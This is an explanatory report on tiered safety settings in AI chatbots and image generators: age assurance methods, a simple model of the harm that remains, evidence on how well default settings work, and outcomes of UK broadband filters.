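# Safety tiers in generative AI: what default settings, opt-in modes and age checks achieve

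## What safety tiers are and how they could reduce harm

A safety tier is one of several versions of an AI service that differ in what the AI will say or make. A restricted mode is a stricter version, such as one for teenagers. A permissive mode allows content that the ordinary service refuses, but if a company offers only a teen version and an ordinary one, the ordinary version counts as the permissive mode. The version a person gets depends on a setting, a payment, their age or an approval.

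Companies offer tiers because the same chatbot or image generator serves people with very different needs. A violent scene that suits a novelist may not suit a thirteen-year-old, and a single rule for both will be too strict for one or too loose for the other. In *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), OpenAI announced a restricted mode of its chatbot for users who say they are 13 to 17 or whose age its software estimates to be under 18. The image generator in Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company SpaceXSI (formerly xAI), launched with a "spicy mode" that users can switch on for sexualised content and partial nudity, as Tom's Guide reported in *Grok launches AI image generator with a NSFW 'spicy mode'*. Developers building products on Google's Gemini models can raise or lower filters for hate speech, sexual material and other categories, according to Google's *Safety settings*.

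These products differ in who chooses the safety tier. OpenAI's software assigns one to teenagers, Grok users choose their own, and developers who build on Gemini choose one for their customers, who may never learn that there was a choice.

### The default, the switch and the check

A tiered service has a default setting, which applies if the user does nothing, and a switch for moving between tiers, such as a menu toggle, a subscription or a line in a developer's code. Some services also have a check that users must pass before they can switch. A setting is a lock, rather than just a default, if users can't change it without passing a check or getting someone else's consent.

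OpenAI's *Reduce sensitive content in ChatGPT* describes a setting that makes the chatbot more cautious about gore, risky viral challenges, sexual, romantic or violent roleplay, and content that promotes unhealthy dieting. Adults can turn it on or off in a menu. For teenagers, it is on by default and they cannot turn it off, though a parent with a linked account may be able to. In a school or company account, an administrator may control it. Once OpenAI identifies an account holder as 18 or older, the setting turns off automatically, and adults who want it have to turn it back on. Classifying a user as a minor or an adult therefore determines both the default and who can change it. If the software mistakes a fourteen-year-old for an adult, the setting will be off by default and the child will be able to control it.

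Defaults can also be permissive. For Gemini 2.5 and later models, Google leaves its adjustable filters off unless a developer turns them on, because it considers the models safe enough without them. Some content, including anything that endangers child safety, stays blocked at every setting and for every customer, so nobody can unlock it by qualifying for a looser tier.

An age restriction is only as effective as the check that enforces it. SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service* (2026) set a minimum age of 13 for Grok, require users to confirm that they meet it, and require anyone aged 13 to 17 to have a parent's permission. The company also says it applies safeguards for minors where the law requires them. But this kind of confirmation relies on users to tell the truth, and a clause requiring parental permission does not by itself involve a parent. In *Age assurance duties under the Online Safety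 Act*, Ofcom, the British communications regulator, lists self-declared age and general contractual restrictions on children's use among the methods it does not consider capable of being highly effective.

### How a service establishes a user's age

Age assurance is any method of establishing a user's age or age range. The simplest is self-declaration, in which users state their age without any check. Stronger methods rely on documents, physical features or records of the user's behaviour.

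Age verification reads a person's age from an identity document or an official record. The difficult part is checking the document. *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2025), a standard from ISO and IEC, requires a system to establish that the document is genuine, belongs to the right person, has not expired and has not been revoked or suspended. A teenager using an older brother's valid passport would fail only the ownership requirement. To check ownership, Persona, the outside company that verifies ages for ChatGPT, compares the photo on the document with a live selfie, according to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*.

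Age verification does not have to reveal who the user is. In one ISO/IEC example, a digital wallet on a phone computes a cryptographic proof that its owner is over 18 and sends the website only that proof.

Age estimation uses software to infer a person's age from their face or another physical trait, such as their voice or hand shape. It needs no document, which helps people who have none, but the result is approximate. In some countries, Persona may ask a ChatGPT user only for a selfie. This check is age estimation because a selfie contains no date of birth, although the menu item that starts it is labelled "Verify age".

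Because age estimates are approximate, a service can set a challenge age above the legal limit. If the limit is 18 and the challenge age is 25, anyone the software judges to be under 25 must prove their age another way. A 16-year-old who looks 19 would pass a cut-off of 18 but has to produce a document under this system, as does a 22-year-old who looks their age. ISO/IEC call the use of several independent methods in sequence "successive validation".

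Age prediction infers a person's age from how they use their account. OpenAI says its signals include the general topics a person discusses, the times of day they use ChatGPT and how long the account has existed. Users don't have to do anything, so a company can apply the method to accounts whose owners would never volunteer for an age check. The prediction can also change, so OpenAI may later move an account it has treated as an adult's into the teen tier.

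Sources define "age inference" differently, so their accuracy figures may not be comparable. ISO/IEC classify the analysis of behaviour as a form of age estimation and reserve "age inference" for verified facts that indirectly imply an age. *First international standard on age assurance sees publication*, an article in the trade publication Biometric Update, applies "age inference" to YouTube's system for judging age from behaviour and preferences. Ofcom uses the term the same way, according to the law firm Wiggin's summary of one of its reports. An error rate for "inference" may therefore describe checks based on bank records in one document and on viewing habits in another.

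Ofcom considers several age-check methods capable of being highly effective, including matching a user to a photo ID, estimating age from a face, and checking a credit card. Debit cards do not count because people under 18 can hold them. A service that uses one of these methods must still show that its own process meets four criteria. Some services ask users their age and then run a model over their activity to see whether the answer is plausible. According to Wiggin, Ofcom does not regard that combination as capable of being highly effective, and it urges businesses to replace it or add an active check.

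All of these methods make two kinds of error. They can pass a minor as an adult, which gives the minor the permissive mode, or treat an adult as a minor, which leads to the restricted mode or a demand for more proof. Either error can be called a "false positive", which the definition adopted by ISO/IEC describes as a positive result where the correct one is negative. The term refers to a minor passed as an adult if the test is for adulthood, and to an adult treated as a minor if the test is for childhood.

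With any given method of estimating age, letting fewer minors pass as adults generally means treating more adults as minors. OpenAI said in *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) that it defaults to the safer experience when it is not confident about someone's age or has incomplete information, which puts more adults in the teen tier. Those adults can appeal through Persona, but minors mistaken for adults have no reason to appeal. OpenAI also stops running age prediction on an account once its holder has verified, so a minor who gets past Persona will not be screened again by that software.

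### Harm to the user and harm to others

Restricted modes for teenagers mainly address harm to the users themselves, who might see or be told something harmful. For ChatGPT for Teens, OpenAI names the areas of self-harm, violence, eating disorders, dangerous activities and explicit sexual or graphic content. The company also instructs the teen version not to use romantic language or encourage emotional dependence.

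Generative AI can also harm people who don't use it. In November 2026 the attorneys general of Virginia and Oregon sued several of Musk's companies over sexualised images made with Grok. Virginia's complaint cites the marketing of "spicy mode" and accuses the companies of removing standard safeguards, as the broadcaster OPB reported in *Sexual images from Elon Musk's AI chatbot harmed consumers* (2026). According to the Virginia Attorney General's Office, in *Attorneys General Jones and Rayfield File Suit Against SpaceX*, Grok could turn one ordinary photograph of a person into a realistic image or video of them nude or engaged in sexual activity, without their knowledge or consent. The people pictured may never have used Grok, and no setting on their own accounts would have protected them.

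Children can be harmed by their own use of AI or by someone else's, and the phrase "child safety" tends to hide the difference. A teen mode might protect a thirteen-year-old user from receiving a sexual reply from a chatbot. But if an adult stranger uses AI to turn a thirteen-year-old's school photo into a sexual image, an age check doesn't protect the child, because it correctly identifies the stranger as an adult.

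It also matters whether the person was looking for the content. Exposure is accidental when someone asks for one thing and gets another, such as a graphic description in answer to a history question, and deliberate when they want the content and make an effort to get it. A chatbot conversation can move from one to the other, as when a teenager starts by asking about healthy eating and twenty messages later asks how to hide a skipped meal. The distinction is still useful because a default works only if people leave it alone, and someone who wants the restricted content has a motive to change it.

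An age check sorts people into groups, but it has no effect until the default and the lock act on those groups. The table below shows the effect each part could have in principle.

| Situation | Default | Lock | Age check |
|---|---|---|---|
| A minor meets harmful content by accident | Can prevent it while the setting stays on | Keeps the setting on | Helps by putting the minor in the restricted mode |
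| A minor goes looking for harmful content | Adds a step, which a determined minor will take | Can prevent it on that service | Makes the lock hold for the minors it identifies |
| An adult meets unwanted content by accident | Can prevent it while the setting stays on | Adds little | No effect |
| A minor sets out to harm someone else | Adds a step | Can prevent it on that service | Makes the lock hold for the minors it identifies |
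| An adult sets out to harm someone else | Adds a step | Helps only if the condition is something other than age | No effect |

Age checks can prevent some harm to others. For example, a working check would keep a fifteen-year-old who wants a fake nude of a classmate out of a permissive image mode. For adults, access would have to depend on something else, such as the purpose of the work or the consent of the person in the photograph. Requiring payment is a weaker safeguard because, although it may discourage casual users, it doesn't show that the person in the photograph consented.

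### A simple model for minors

A small calculation shows how the parts combine for the minors who use a service. Take as the starting point the harm that would occur if all of them used the permissive mode, and call that amount 1. Four quantities then determine how much harm remains after the company introduces a restricted mode with an age check:

- p is the share of minors passed as adults.
- r is the harm left in the restricted mode, relative to the permissive one.
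- d is the share of blocked minors who leave for another service that does not block them. This movement is displacement.
- h is the harm on that other service, again relative to the permissive mode.

The minors who pass as adults experience the full harm, which contributes p. The rest, a share of 1 − p, either stay in the restricted mode or leave. Adding the groups gives:

Harm remaining = p + (1 − p)[(1 − d)r + dh]

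Suppose, for illustration, that p = 0.10, r = 0.25, d = 0.20 and h = 1. Out of 1,000 minors, 100 pass as adults and experience 100 units of harm. The check identifies the other 900, of whom 180 leave for a service as harmful as the permissive mode and experience 180 units there. The remaining 720 stay and experience a quarter of the original harm each, which adds another 180 units. The total is 460 units, compared with 1,000 without the tier, so the tier cuts harm by 54%.

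The next table changes the illustrative values a little at a time.

| Case | p | r | d | h | Harm remaining | Cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting values | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 1 | 0.46 | 54% |
| Perfect age check | 0 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 1 | 0.40 | 60% |
| No displacement | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0 | any | 0.325 | 67.5% |
| Perfect restricted mode | 0.10 | 0 | 0.20 | 1 | 0.28 | 72% |
| Perfect check and perfect mode | 0 | 0 | 0.20 | 1 | 0.20 | 80% |
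| Other service twice as harmful | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 2 | 0.64 | 36% |

With these numbers, a perfect age check would raise the cut by six percentage points and a perfect restricted mode would raise it by eighteen. When h = 1, the cut is (1 − p)(1 − d)(1 − r), or 0.90 × 0.80 × 0.75 = 0.54. The age check already succeeds for 90% of minors, so it has little room to improve, while the restricted mode still lets through a quarter of the harm. Different starting values can reverse the order. If users only had to state their age and half of all minors lied, p would be 0.50 and the cut only 30%. A perfect check would then raise the cut to 60%, and a perfect restricted mode would raise it to 40%.

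The four quantities also affect one another. A company that makes its teen mode stricter lowers r, but may raise d by annoying more teenagers into leaving. If r fell from 0.25 to 0.10 while d rose from 0.20 to 0.40, the cut in harm would shrink from 54% to about 49%. With r and d at their starting values, the tier stops helping once the other service is four times as harmful as the permissive mode. Beyond that point the tier increases harm, and a more accurate age check increases it further by sending more minors to the other service.

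The minors who work hardest to pass as adults may be the ones who most want the permissive mode and would use it most heavily. If the 10% who pass would have accounted for 30% of the original harm, then harm falls by 42%. A study that reports only the share of minors who get through would not show this. The model also leaves out what a teenager loses when a cautious chatbot refuses a useful answer, and the trouble to adults treated as minors.

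The model leaves out adults who harm other people, because all four quantities describe minors and the starting point is harm among minors. If a 35-year-old man with a valid passport wants to make a fake nude of a colleague, the age check correctly classifies him as an adult and gives him the permissive mode. Reducing p to zero would not protect the colleague. The check also does little to make him traceable, at least where a company has designed it to protect privacy. Persona deletes a ChatGPT user's selfie or ID within seven days, and OpenAI receives only a date of birth or an age prediction. A limit on what the permissive mode will make for anyone, like the limits Google keeps in force at every filter setting, would help the colleague. The model cannot represent such a limit because it fixes the harm of the permissive mode at 1.

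## Experiments on default settings

Users can change a default setting, so its effect depends on how many do. Since about 2000, economists and psychologists have studied defaults in retirement savings, organ donation, tax refunds and many smaller choices. None of the experiments described below tested an AI product, so applying their results to chatbots or image generators is reasoning by analogy.

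Researchers usually treat a default as a kind of nudge, a change in how a choice is presented that steers people without removing any option.

### Why people keep a default

The simplest reason people keep default settings is that opting out takes effort. It may require only a form, a phone call or a few clicks, but people put off even small tasks. *When a Nudge Isn't Enough* (Bronchetti, Dee and colleagues, 2013) describes how someone who avoids a decision today plans to make it later, then prefers to wait again when the time comes. If users can change a setting at any time, they have no deadline and can keep delaying indefinitely.

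People also read a default as advice from whoever set it. *Nudgeability* (De Ridder, Kroese and van Gestel, 2021) reviews experiments in which people picked university courses in an imaginary scenario. Preselecting some of the courses influenced participants more when they learned that the university administration had made the selection. Fear of regret also leads people to keep defaults, because a mistake made by acting tends to feel worse than one made by doing nothing.

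A third explanation is that people treat the default as something they already have. They tend to feel a loss more strongly than a gain of the same size, which psychologists call loss aversion. Turning on an image generator's filter can feel like giving something up if the filter is off by default, while turning off a filter that is on by default means giving up protection.

Defaults also work on people who know about them. According to de Ridder and colleagues, telling people that a default exists, what it is for or how it works does not significantly weaken it. In one study, twice as many participants kept the default after hearing about it. Most of these studies used imaginary scenarios, but they suggest that a company can announce a protective setting without losing much of its effect.

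### Pensions and organ donation

The best-known field evidence comes from the economists Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea, who in 2001 reported on a US company that had begun to enrol new employees automatically in its 401(k), a workplace retirement savings plan, unless they opted out. White (2021), in *The Limits of Defaults*, reports that 86% of new employees joined when enrolment was the default, compared with 50% when they had to sign up themselves.

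Conditions favoured that default. It set aside a small part of each person's pay, and Bronchetti and colleagues point out that automatic contributions of this kind match what relatively well-off employees already say they want to do. When a British firm set its default contribution at 12% of pay, only 25% of employees kept it.

In 2003 the behavioural scientists Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein ran an online experiment on organ donation with 161 people. They asked one group to imagine moving to a state where residents were not donors unless they signed up. A second group imagined a state where everyone was a donor unless they opted out, and a third had to choose with no default. Changing the default answer took one mouse click. In the first group 42% agreed to be donors, in the second 82%, and in the third 79%.

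Making people donors by default produced about the same share of donors as asking them to choose, and most people who had to choose said yes. Making them non-donors by default cut that share almost in half. A click takes almost no effort, so effort alone can't explain the gap. But the choice was hypothetical, which gave participants little reason to resist the default.

Johnson and Goldstein then compared European countries. In the four where people had to opt in, between 4% and 28% of the population counted as consenting. Among the countries where the law presumed consent, the rate was lowest in Sweden, at 86%, and above 99% in most of the others. The Netherlands, an opt-in country of 15.8 million people, had sent more than 12 million letters asking citizens to register, but they did not change the consent rate.

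These figures count an Austrian who had never thought about organ donation as consenting. Registration also does not guarantee a donation, because families may object, doctors may hesitate to rely on a default, and there may be no suitable recipient. Johnson and Goldstein looked at actual donations from 1991 to 2001, adjusting for differences in transplant infrastructure, education and religion. They estimated that presumed consent raised donors from 14.1 to 16.4 per million people, or about 16%. Another team, using 1999 data and more countries in Eastern Europe, estimated an increase from 10.8 to 16.9 per million. Such comparisons cannot fully separate the effect of the default from other differences between countries. *Does changing defaults save lives* (2019), a review of the research on presumed consent, calls the policy one factor among many and stresses investment in the health services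 that recover and transplant organs.

A gap of nearly 60 percentage points in recorded consent to organ donation was associated with a few more donors per million people. Similarly, when an AI company reports how many teenagers remain in its restricted mode, the figure shows that they stayed with that setting but does not measure how much harm the default prevented.

### How large the average effect is

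Researchers combine studies that measured different things by converting each result into an effect size. The usual effect size, d, is the difference between two groups divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals vary. For a choice between two options, researchers can convert d back into percentages. For example, if half of people would pick an option when it is not the default, a d of 0.68 means that about 77% would pick it when it is the default.

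*When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz et al., 2019) combined 58 studies with 73,675 participants and found that, on average, people chose an option more often when it was the default. The results varied widely. Most studies found this effect, several found no effect and two found the opposite.

In 2022 Stephanie Mertens and colleagues published a larger analysis of all kinds of nudges, covering 447 effect sizes from 212 publications. The average effect size was 0.43. Nudges that changed the structure of a choice, such as defaults, worked better than nudges that supplied information. *How well do nudges work*, a summary of the analysis, adds that about 15% of interventions might backfire.

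Both averages depend on which studies were published. Publication bias arises when studies with striking results are more likely to be published than studies that found nothing. If 100 teams test a nudge that has no effect, two or three will get a statistically significant result in the hoped-for direction by chance. If only those teams publish, the nudge will appear to work in every published study. Small studies make the problem worse, because only a large effect can reach significance in a small sample.

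In *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022) reanalysed the Mertens data to correct for this. They combined several statistical models, giving the most weight to those that best predicted the data. Some models estimate how likely significant and non-significant results were to be published. Others check whether less precise studies report larger effects, a typical sign of missing results. The average effect fell from 0.43 to 0.04, or to 0.11 when the team kept only the most precise estimate from each study.

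After the correction, an effect remained more plausible for structural nudges. Their average effect fell from 0.58 to 0.12, or to 0.23 with the most precise estimates, and the plausible range ran from zero to more than 0.4 in both cases. Maier and colleagues also calculated Bayes factors, which compare how well "no effect" and "some effect" predict the data. For information nudges, the Bayes factor was about 34 to 1 in favour of no effect. For structural nudges, it was almost even in the main analysis and about 3 to 1 in favour of an effect in the analysis of the most precise estimates.

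The next table converts these averages into the share of people who would choose an option that half would choose anyway.

| Analysis | What it covers | Average d | Share choosing the option, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jachimowicz and colleagues | Defaults | 0.68 | 77% |
| Mertens and colleagues | All nudges | 0.43 | 69% |
| Maier and colleagues, before correction | Structural nudges | 0.58 | 74% |
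| Maier and colleagues, after correction | Structural nudges | 0.12 to 0.23 | 55% to 60% |
| Maier and colleagues, after correction | All nudges | 0.04 to 0.11 | 52% to 55% |

The correction is open to dispute. *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026), on the blog Replication Index, points out that 91% of the observed effects were positive. A model in which the true effects follow a symmetrical bell curve can place their average near zero only if many negative results went unpublished. But if most nudges do very little, a few do a lot and hardly any backfire, the published results would look much the same without many unpublished negative results, so the data cannot show which account is right.

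Replication Index also calculates that, under the model Maier and colleagues used, nudges that truly work in the intended direction have an average effect of 0.26. An average of zero across all nudges is therefore compatible with many of them being effective. The 0.26 figure is less helpful for planning a new nudge, because averaging only the effects above zero guarantees a positive result, and a company choosing a default does not know beforehand whether it will work.

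The statistics blog Data Colada went further and called averages across such different nudges meaningless. Larger portions in a cafeteria and a pension default may both count as nudges, but the average of their effects describes neither. Maier and colleagues had also found that effects varied widely, and accepted that some nudges might work even where the average was zero.

DellaVigna and Linos (2022), in *RCTs to Scale*, avoided much of the problem of selective publication by collecting every trial, successful or not, that two large US "nudge units" (teams that test nudges for government) had run. Across 126 trials and 23 million people, the average nudge raised take-up of the desired action by 1.4 percentage points, from a base of about 17.5%. The average was 8.7 points in a comparison sample of trials from academic journals. DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70% of the difference to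 selective publication, made worse by small samples, and most of the rest to differences in the nudges themselves.

Later work reached similar conclusions. *A Meta-Meta-Analysis of Behavior Change Interventions* (Kaiser, Kloidt and colleagues, 2025) combined 269 earlier meta-analyses, which also covered incentives and training. Correcting for publication bias lowered the average effect from 0.173 to 0.063. *Generalizability of choice architecture interventions*, a review by Szaszi, Goldstein (of the organ donation study) and colleagues, concludes that researchers can't yet reliably predict whether a given nudge will work, do nothing or backfire.

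None of these corrected figures measures the effect of defaults alone. The structural group in the Mertens data includes other interventions, such as changes in portion size, and the government trials covered many kinds of nudge. The figure of 0.68 for defaults is probably too high, because it comes from the kind of literature in which the other analyses found serious bias. Individual field studies are better evidence that defaults can have large effects. In the pension studies, for example, researchers observed real decisions by whole groups of employees, and automatic enrolment repeatedly raised participation.

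### How long a default lasts

Even the pension result looks smaller over a longer period. In *Smaller than We Thought?*, Choi, Laibson and colleagues (2024) studied nine US firms that had introduced automatic enrolment, automatic yearly increases in contributions, or both. They compared 62,430 employees hired in the year after the change with 55,937 hired in the year before. Extrapolating from the first year of employment, as readers of early research might have done, would suggest that the policies raised saving by 2.6% of income. When they followed employees for longer and counted only money that stayed in the plans, the increase was 0.6% of income.

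Some causes of the shortfall are specific to pensions. Employees who leave early may forfeit part of their employer's contributions, and people who change jobs withdraw 42% of their balances. Two other causes could apply to almost any default.

One reason the effect of a default can shrink over time is that the comparison group catches up. At the firm, employees without automatic enrollment raised their contributions faster than those with it, which closed part of the initial gap. The same could happen with an AI setting, because some people who want a more restricted or more permissive mode than the default will eventually find it.

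People also opt out when a default repeatedly requires something new of them. Earlier research suggested that about 85% of employees accept automatic savings increases, but that estimate mostly counted people who had not opted out before the first increase was due. Choi and colleagues measured acceptance when the increases were due, in 21 plans. On average, 43% of employees accepted the first increase, 36% the second and 29% the third. Acceptance was higher, at 60% to 63%, among customers of the investment company Vanguard. The researchers suggest that employees in their sample may have been more aware of each date.

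Findings on pension defaults may not carry over to AI settings, because people can go years without noticing a pension default, while users notice a content filter every time it blocks a request. Each refusal gives them another reason to look for the setting that turns it off. More users will probably leave a filter on if it rarely interferes with ordinary use than if it often blocks harmless questions, although the pension studies can't be used to estimate how many more.

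### People who already know what they want

The experiment by Bronchetti and colleagues comes closest to the situation of a user with a firm plan. It ran during the 2010 tax season at eight free tax-preparation sites for people on low incomes near Philadelphia. The 259 participants were due an average refund of about $1,900. Tax preparers offered some of them the chance to put part of the refund into US savings bonds. For the others, a fixed share of about 10% would go into bonds unless they opted out.

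Making bond purchases the default had no detectable effect. About 9% of people bought bonds with or without the default, according to *A Nudge Isn't Always Enough*, a summary by the Center for Retirement Research at Boston College. The study was small, but precise enough to rule out an effect one-fifth as large as those found for pension enrolment.

The most likely explanation is that participants already planned to spend the money. Only 17% said they planned to save any of the refund, and nearly 70% had trouble paying bills. When asked why people turned down the default, the tax preparers most often said that people had come in intending to spend the refund. Someone with high-interest credit card debt may also have been right to refuse.

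The default may also have failed because it could not benefit from procrastination. Participants had to decide on the spot and could not reverse a bond purchase afterwards. The comparison group also had to give an answer, which may have prompted some people to save who would otherwise have put it off. Bronchetti and colleagues acknowledge that both features set their experiment apart from the pension studies. The result is therefore good evidence that a default can fail completely, but weaker evidence that strong intentions were the only cause.

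Other experiments support the idea that a default's effect depends on people's intentions. De Ridder and colleagues describe one in which a default promoting environmentally friendly products worked better on people who already cared about the environment. These people were also more likely to reject the default when it promoted the less environmentally friendly product. In another experiment, a default encouraging hotel guests to reuse towels had much less effect on committed environmentalists, who meant to reuse them anyway.

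From such results, de Ridder and colleagues propose that a nudge has the least influence on people with strong preferences in either direction and the most on those in the middle, who are either indifferent or ambivalent, meaning that they want two incompatible things. The researchers present this as a hypothesis, since few studies have tested preferences directly and most concern mild subjects such as snacks and plastic waste. *When in Doubt, Follow the Crowd?* also describes the direct tests as few. In one of those tests, moving the smallest cups of sugary drink to a more prominent position had no additional effect on people whose preferences were already strong.

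For AI settings, this distinguishes indifferent users, who would accept either mode and probably meet harmful content only by accident, from determined users, who want restricted content enough to seek it out. Some teenagers fit neither description. A girl recovering from an eating disorder may want tips on fasting and wish she didn't, and a restricted default might help her on a day when she is undecided. However, the evidence on ambivalence comes from nudges that told people what others had chosen, so it doesn't show that a default works equally well on a compulsion.

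### Companies that want users to switch

In the tax experiment, the people presenting the choice had nothing to gain from a refusal. In *When Nudges Fail*, the legal scholar Lauren Willis (2013) examined a default that companies had reasons to undermine. US rules required banks to leave overdraft coverage off for certain card transactions unless the customer agreed to it. When the account is empty, the bank declines the payment unless the customer has coverage, in which case it pays and can charge a fee. Each customer who keeps the default may therefore cost the bank money.

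Keeping a default normally takes less effort than changing it, but in a post on the blog Credit Slips, Willis wrote that banks had made this default more of a burden to keep than to leave. A company in that position can also weaken the other mechanisms that make defaults stick. It can recommend the alternative, so that people don't take the default as its advice, and it can describe the default as the loss of a service. De Ridder and colleagues mention a finding that asking people to list the good points of the other option can eliminate a default's effect, which suggests how well these tactics could work.

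Willis also warned that a protective default could keep most customers but lose those who would benefit most from it, because a company can design the opt-out process to attract them. In her view, such defaults may do little more than help firms head off demands for stricter rules, and they are unlikely to work against a motivated company unless regulators also restrict what it may do. Her article is a legal analysis of one default and does not measure how much of the opting out was due to the banks' tactics. But the banks had a clear incentive to encourage it, and pension studies are not evidence against her objection, because the employers in them chose the default and had no wish to defeat it.

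### What carries over to AI settings

Users with no strong preference should be the most likely to keep a chatbot's restricted default, especially if they seldom notice it. As with automatic pension enrolment, they can put off changing the setting and may take it as the company's recommendation. The same inertia keeps people in a permissive default. Google turns Gemini's adjustable filters off by default, and a developer with no strong opinion will probably leave them off.

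Default restrictions work least well on determined users, who may account for much of the harm. Suppose a service with 900 indifferent users and 100 determined ones turns on a restricted mode that anyone can turn off. If 90% of the indifferent users and 20% of the determined users keep the setting, 830 of the 1,000 users (83%) stay in the restricted mode, even though 80 of the determined users have left it.

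How much harm this prevents depends on which users account for it. If the harm is accidental exposure spread evenly over all users, and the restricted mode blocks everything it should, the default prevents 83% of it. If the 100 determined users account for 70% of the harm, the default prevents only 41%, which is nine-tenths of the 30% from indifferent users plus one-fifth of the 70% from determined users. The company would report the same share of users in the restricted mode in both cases.

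A company's interests could move these numbers in either direction. A company that worries about lawsuits, or about parents cancelling subscriptions, has reason to make a restricted mode pleasant to use and tedious to leave. One that sells a permissive mode as an attraction has reason to make switching to it easy and appealing. Advertising a "spicy mode" already encourages users to switch, and doing so may take only a single tap. When the company gains from the switch, the overdraft case is a better guide to what users will do than the pension plans.

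Research on adults' savings is weak evidence of how fourteen-year-olds respond to defaults. They may be more curious about forbidden material, quicker to find the settings menu and less likely to treat a company's default as good advice. Internet filters and Instagram's Teen Accounts are closer comparisons, although some of their settings are locked as well as on by default, so the child can't choose to change them.

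## Filters and teen accounts switched on by default

In July 2013 Britain's four largest broadband providers, BT, Sky, TalkTalk and Virgin Media, agreed with the government to offer all new customers a family filter by the end of the year (SCL, *Ofcom Report on Internet Safety Measures*, 2014). The filter runs on the provider's network and covers every device on the home connection. It blocks categories of website, such as pornography, dating and self-harm, and the account holder can turn it off at any time. The providers introduced it in different ways, and Sky later changed its approach, so their customer figures allow a rough comparison of defaults.

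### Take-up of broadband filters

New customers had to answer a question about the filter when they signed up. "Yes" was already selected, so anyone who just clicked "next" got it, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Netizens Unmoved by ISP-level Porn Filters*. Yet Ofcom reported in July 2014 that only 4% of new customers at Virgin Media, 5% at BT and 8% at Sky had set up the filter. In *Ofcom report shows consumers don’t want filters*, Open Rights Group took these figures as a sign that people did not want it. At Virgin Media, though, about 65% of new customers never saw the question, mainly because of what installation engineers did, according to a BBC story archived by News Sniffer.

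TalkTalk did much better, at 36%. When the company first introduced its filter, without a preselected answer, only 20% of its customers had turned it on. TalkTalk credited the preselected box for its success, but the other three companies used one too, so it can't fully explain the difference. TalkTalk had also offered its filter since 2011, well before its competitors.

The change at Sky was much larger. Sky launched its filter in November 2013 and left existing customers to turn it on themselves. A year later 3% had done so, according to The Independent. In January 2015 Sky emailed existing customers to ask for a decision and switched the filter on for those who did not reply. Most ignored the email, and only 27 people contacted the call centre about the plan, according to another BBC story archived by News Sniffer. By June 2015 between 30% and 40% of Sky's customers had the filter on,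 according to Ofcom figures reported in ISPreview's *UK Home Broadband ISP Users Shun Adult Internet Content Filters* (2015). The share was 14% at TalkTalk, 12.4% at Virgin Media and 6% at BT.

| Customers | What happened if they did nothing | Share with the filter on |
|---|---|---|
| Sky, existing customers, a year after launch | No filter | 3% |
| TalkTalk, when it introduced the filter | They had to choose | 20% |
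| BT, Sky and Virgin Media, new customers, 2014 | They had to answer, with "yes" preselected | 4% to 8% |
| TalkTalk, new customers, 2014 | They had to answer, with "yes" preselected | 36% |
| Sky, new and existing customers, June 2015 | Sky switched the filter on | 30% to 40% |

A preselected box appears to be a weaker default than switching the filter on for customers who don't answer an email. Customers filling in a form see the question and can untick the box with one click, while those who ignore an email may never think about filters at all. Some of Sky's customers probably did think about them later. If most existing customers ignored the email but no more than 40% of all customers had the filter in June, either Sky had not yet switched it on for everyone or many people had turned it off.

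The providers' figures also include homes without children, where switching on a filter raises take-up without making any child safer. Ofcom's survey of parents with children aged 5 to 15 is more relevant, and it found a smaller change. The share who said they used these filters rose from 21% in 2014 to 26% in 2015. Sky nevertheless decided to switch the filter on automatically for new customers from 2016, expecting "much greater use of home filters" (Sky, 2015).

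### Exposure in filtered and unfiltered homes

Two Oxford researchers, Andrew Przybylski and Victoria Nash, investigated whether children in filtered homes had fewer bad experiences online. For their 2017 paper, *Internet Filtering Technology and Aversive Online Experiences in Adolescents*, they analysed interviews with 515 British adolescents aged 12 to 15 and their caregivers. Of the caregivers, 115 said they used their internet provider's filter, 277 said they did not, and 123 did not know. The adolescents reported whether they had been through any of seven unpleasant experiences in the past year, such as seeing something sexual that made them uncomfortable or receiving a frightening message.

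Homes with filters did no better on any of the seven measures, and they did worse on one, feeling pressure to share photos or personal information. Bayes factors for no effect over a benefit ranged from 1.4 (almost no evidence) to 12 (fairly strong evidence). Filters also made no detectable difference among adolescents who did not know how to disable them.

The study was a weak test of what filters are for, although Przybylski and Nash called its results convincing evidence that filters were ineffective. Only 2% of the adolescents, about ten people, reported seeing something sexual that made them uncomfortable. With so few cases, even a filter that prevented half of them could easily have had no detectable effect. Website filters mostly don't address some of the other experiences, such as losing money to fraud or having a password misused.

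In their next paper, *Internet Filtering and Adolescent Exposure to Online Sexual Material* (2018), Przybylski and Nash used two surveys of pairs of children and caregivers. The first, from 2010, covered 13,176 pairs in 25 European countries, with children aged 11 to 16. The second was a new survey of 1,004 British pairs, with children aged 14 or 15. The children answered in private whether they had seen four kinds of sexual images, over the past year in the European survey and over the past six months in the British one.

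The researchers calculated how many homes must use a filter to spare one child an exposure, adapting a measure from medicine, the number of patients a doctor must treat for one more to benefit. In the European data, 23% of children in unfiltered homes had seen at least one kind of image, compared with 16% in filtered homes. The unrounded difference is 6.7 percentage points, which works out to one child spared for every 15 homes that use a filter (100 divided by 6.7).

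| Material seen | Europe, unfiltered | Europe, filtered | Homes filtered per child spared | Britain, unfiltered | Britain, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity | 17% | 12% | 17 | 36% | 32% |
| Private parts | 12% | 8% | 26 | 26% | 26% |
| People having sex | 13% | 9% | 24 | 20% | 23% |
| Violent sex | 4% | 2% | 77 | 7% | 14% |
| Any of these | 23% | 16% | 15 | 39% | 39% |

Przybylski and Nash had decided that a filter would be worthwhile in practice if fewer than ten homes had to use it to spare one child. That standard is hard to meet when the harm is uncommon. About 3.7% of children in unfiltered European homes had seen violent sexual images, so even a perfect filter would have to be used in 27 homes to spare one child, and would fail the test. The threshold comes from medicine, where treatments can be expensive and have side effects. Ticking a box takes a family little effort,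 although filters also block some legitimate pages about health, relationships and sexuality, and Przybylski and Nash worry most about teenagers who have nowhere else to look. A fall from 23% to 16% would mean that filters spared more than a quarter of the children who would otherwise have seen such images, and many parents would consider that worthwhile.

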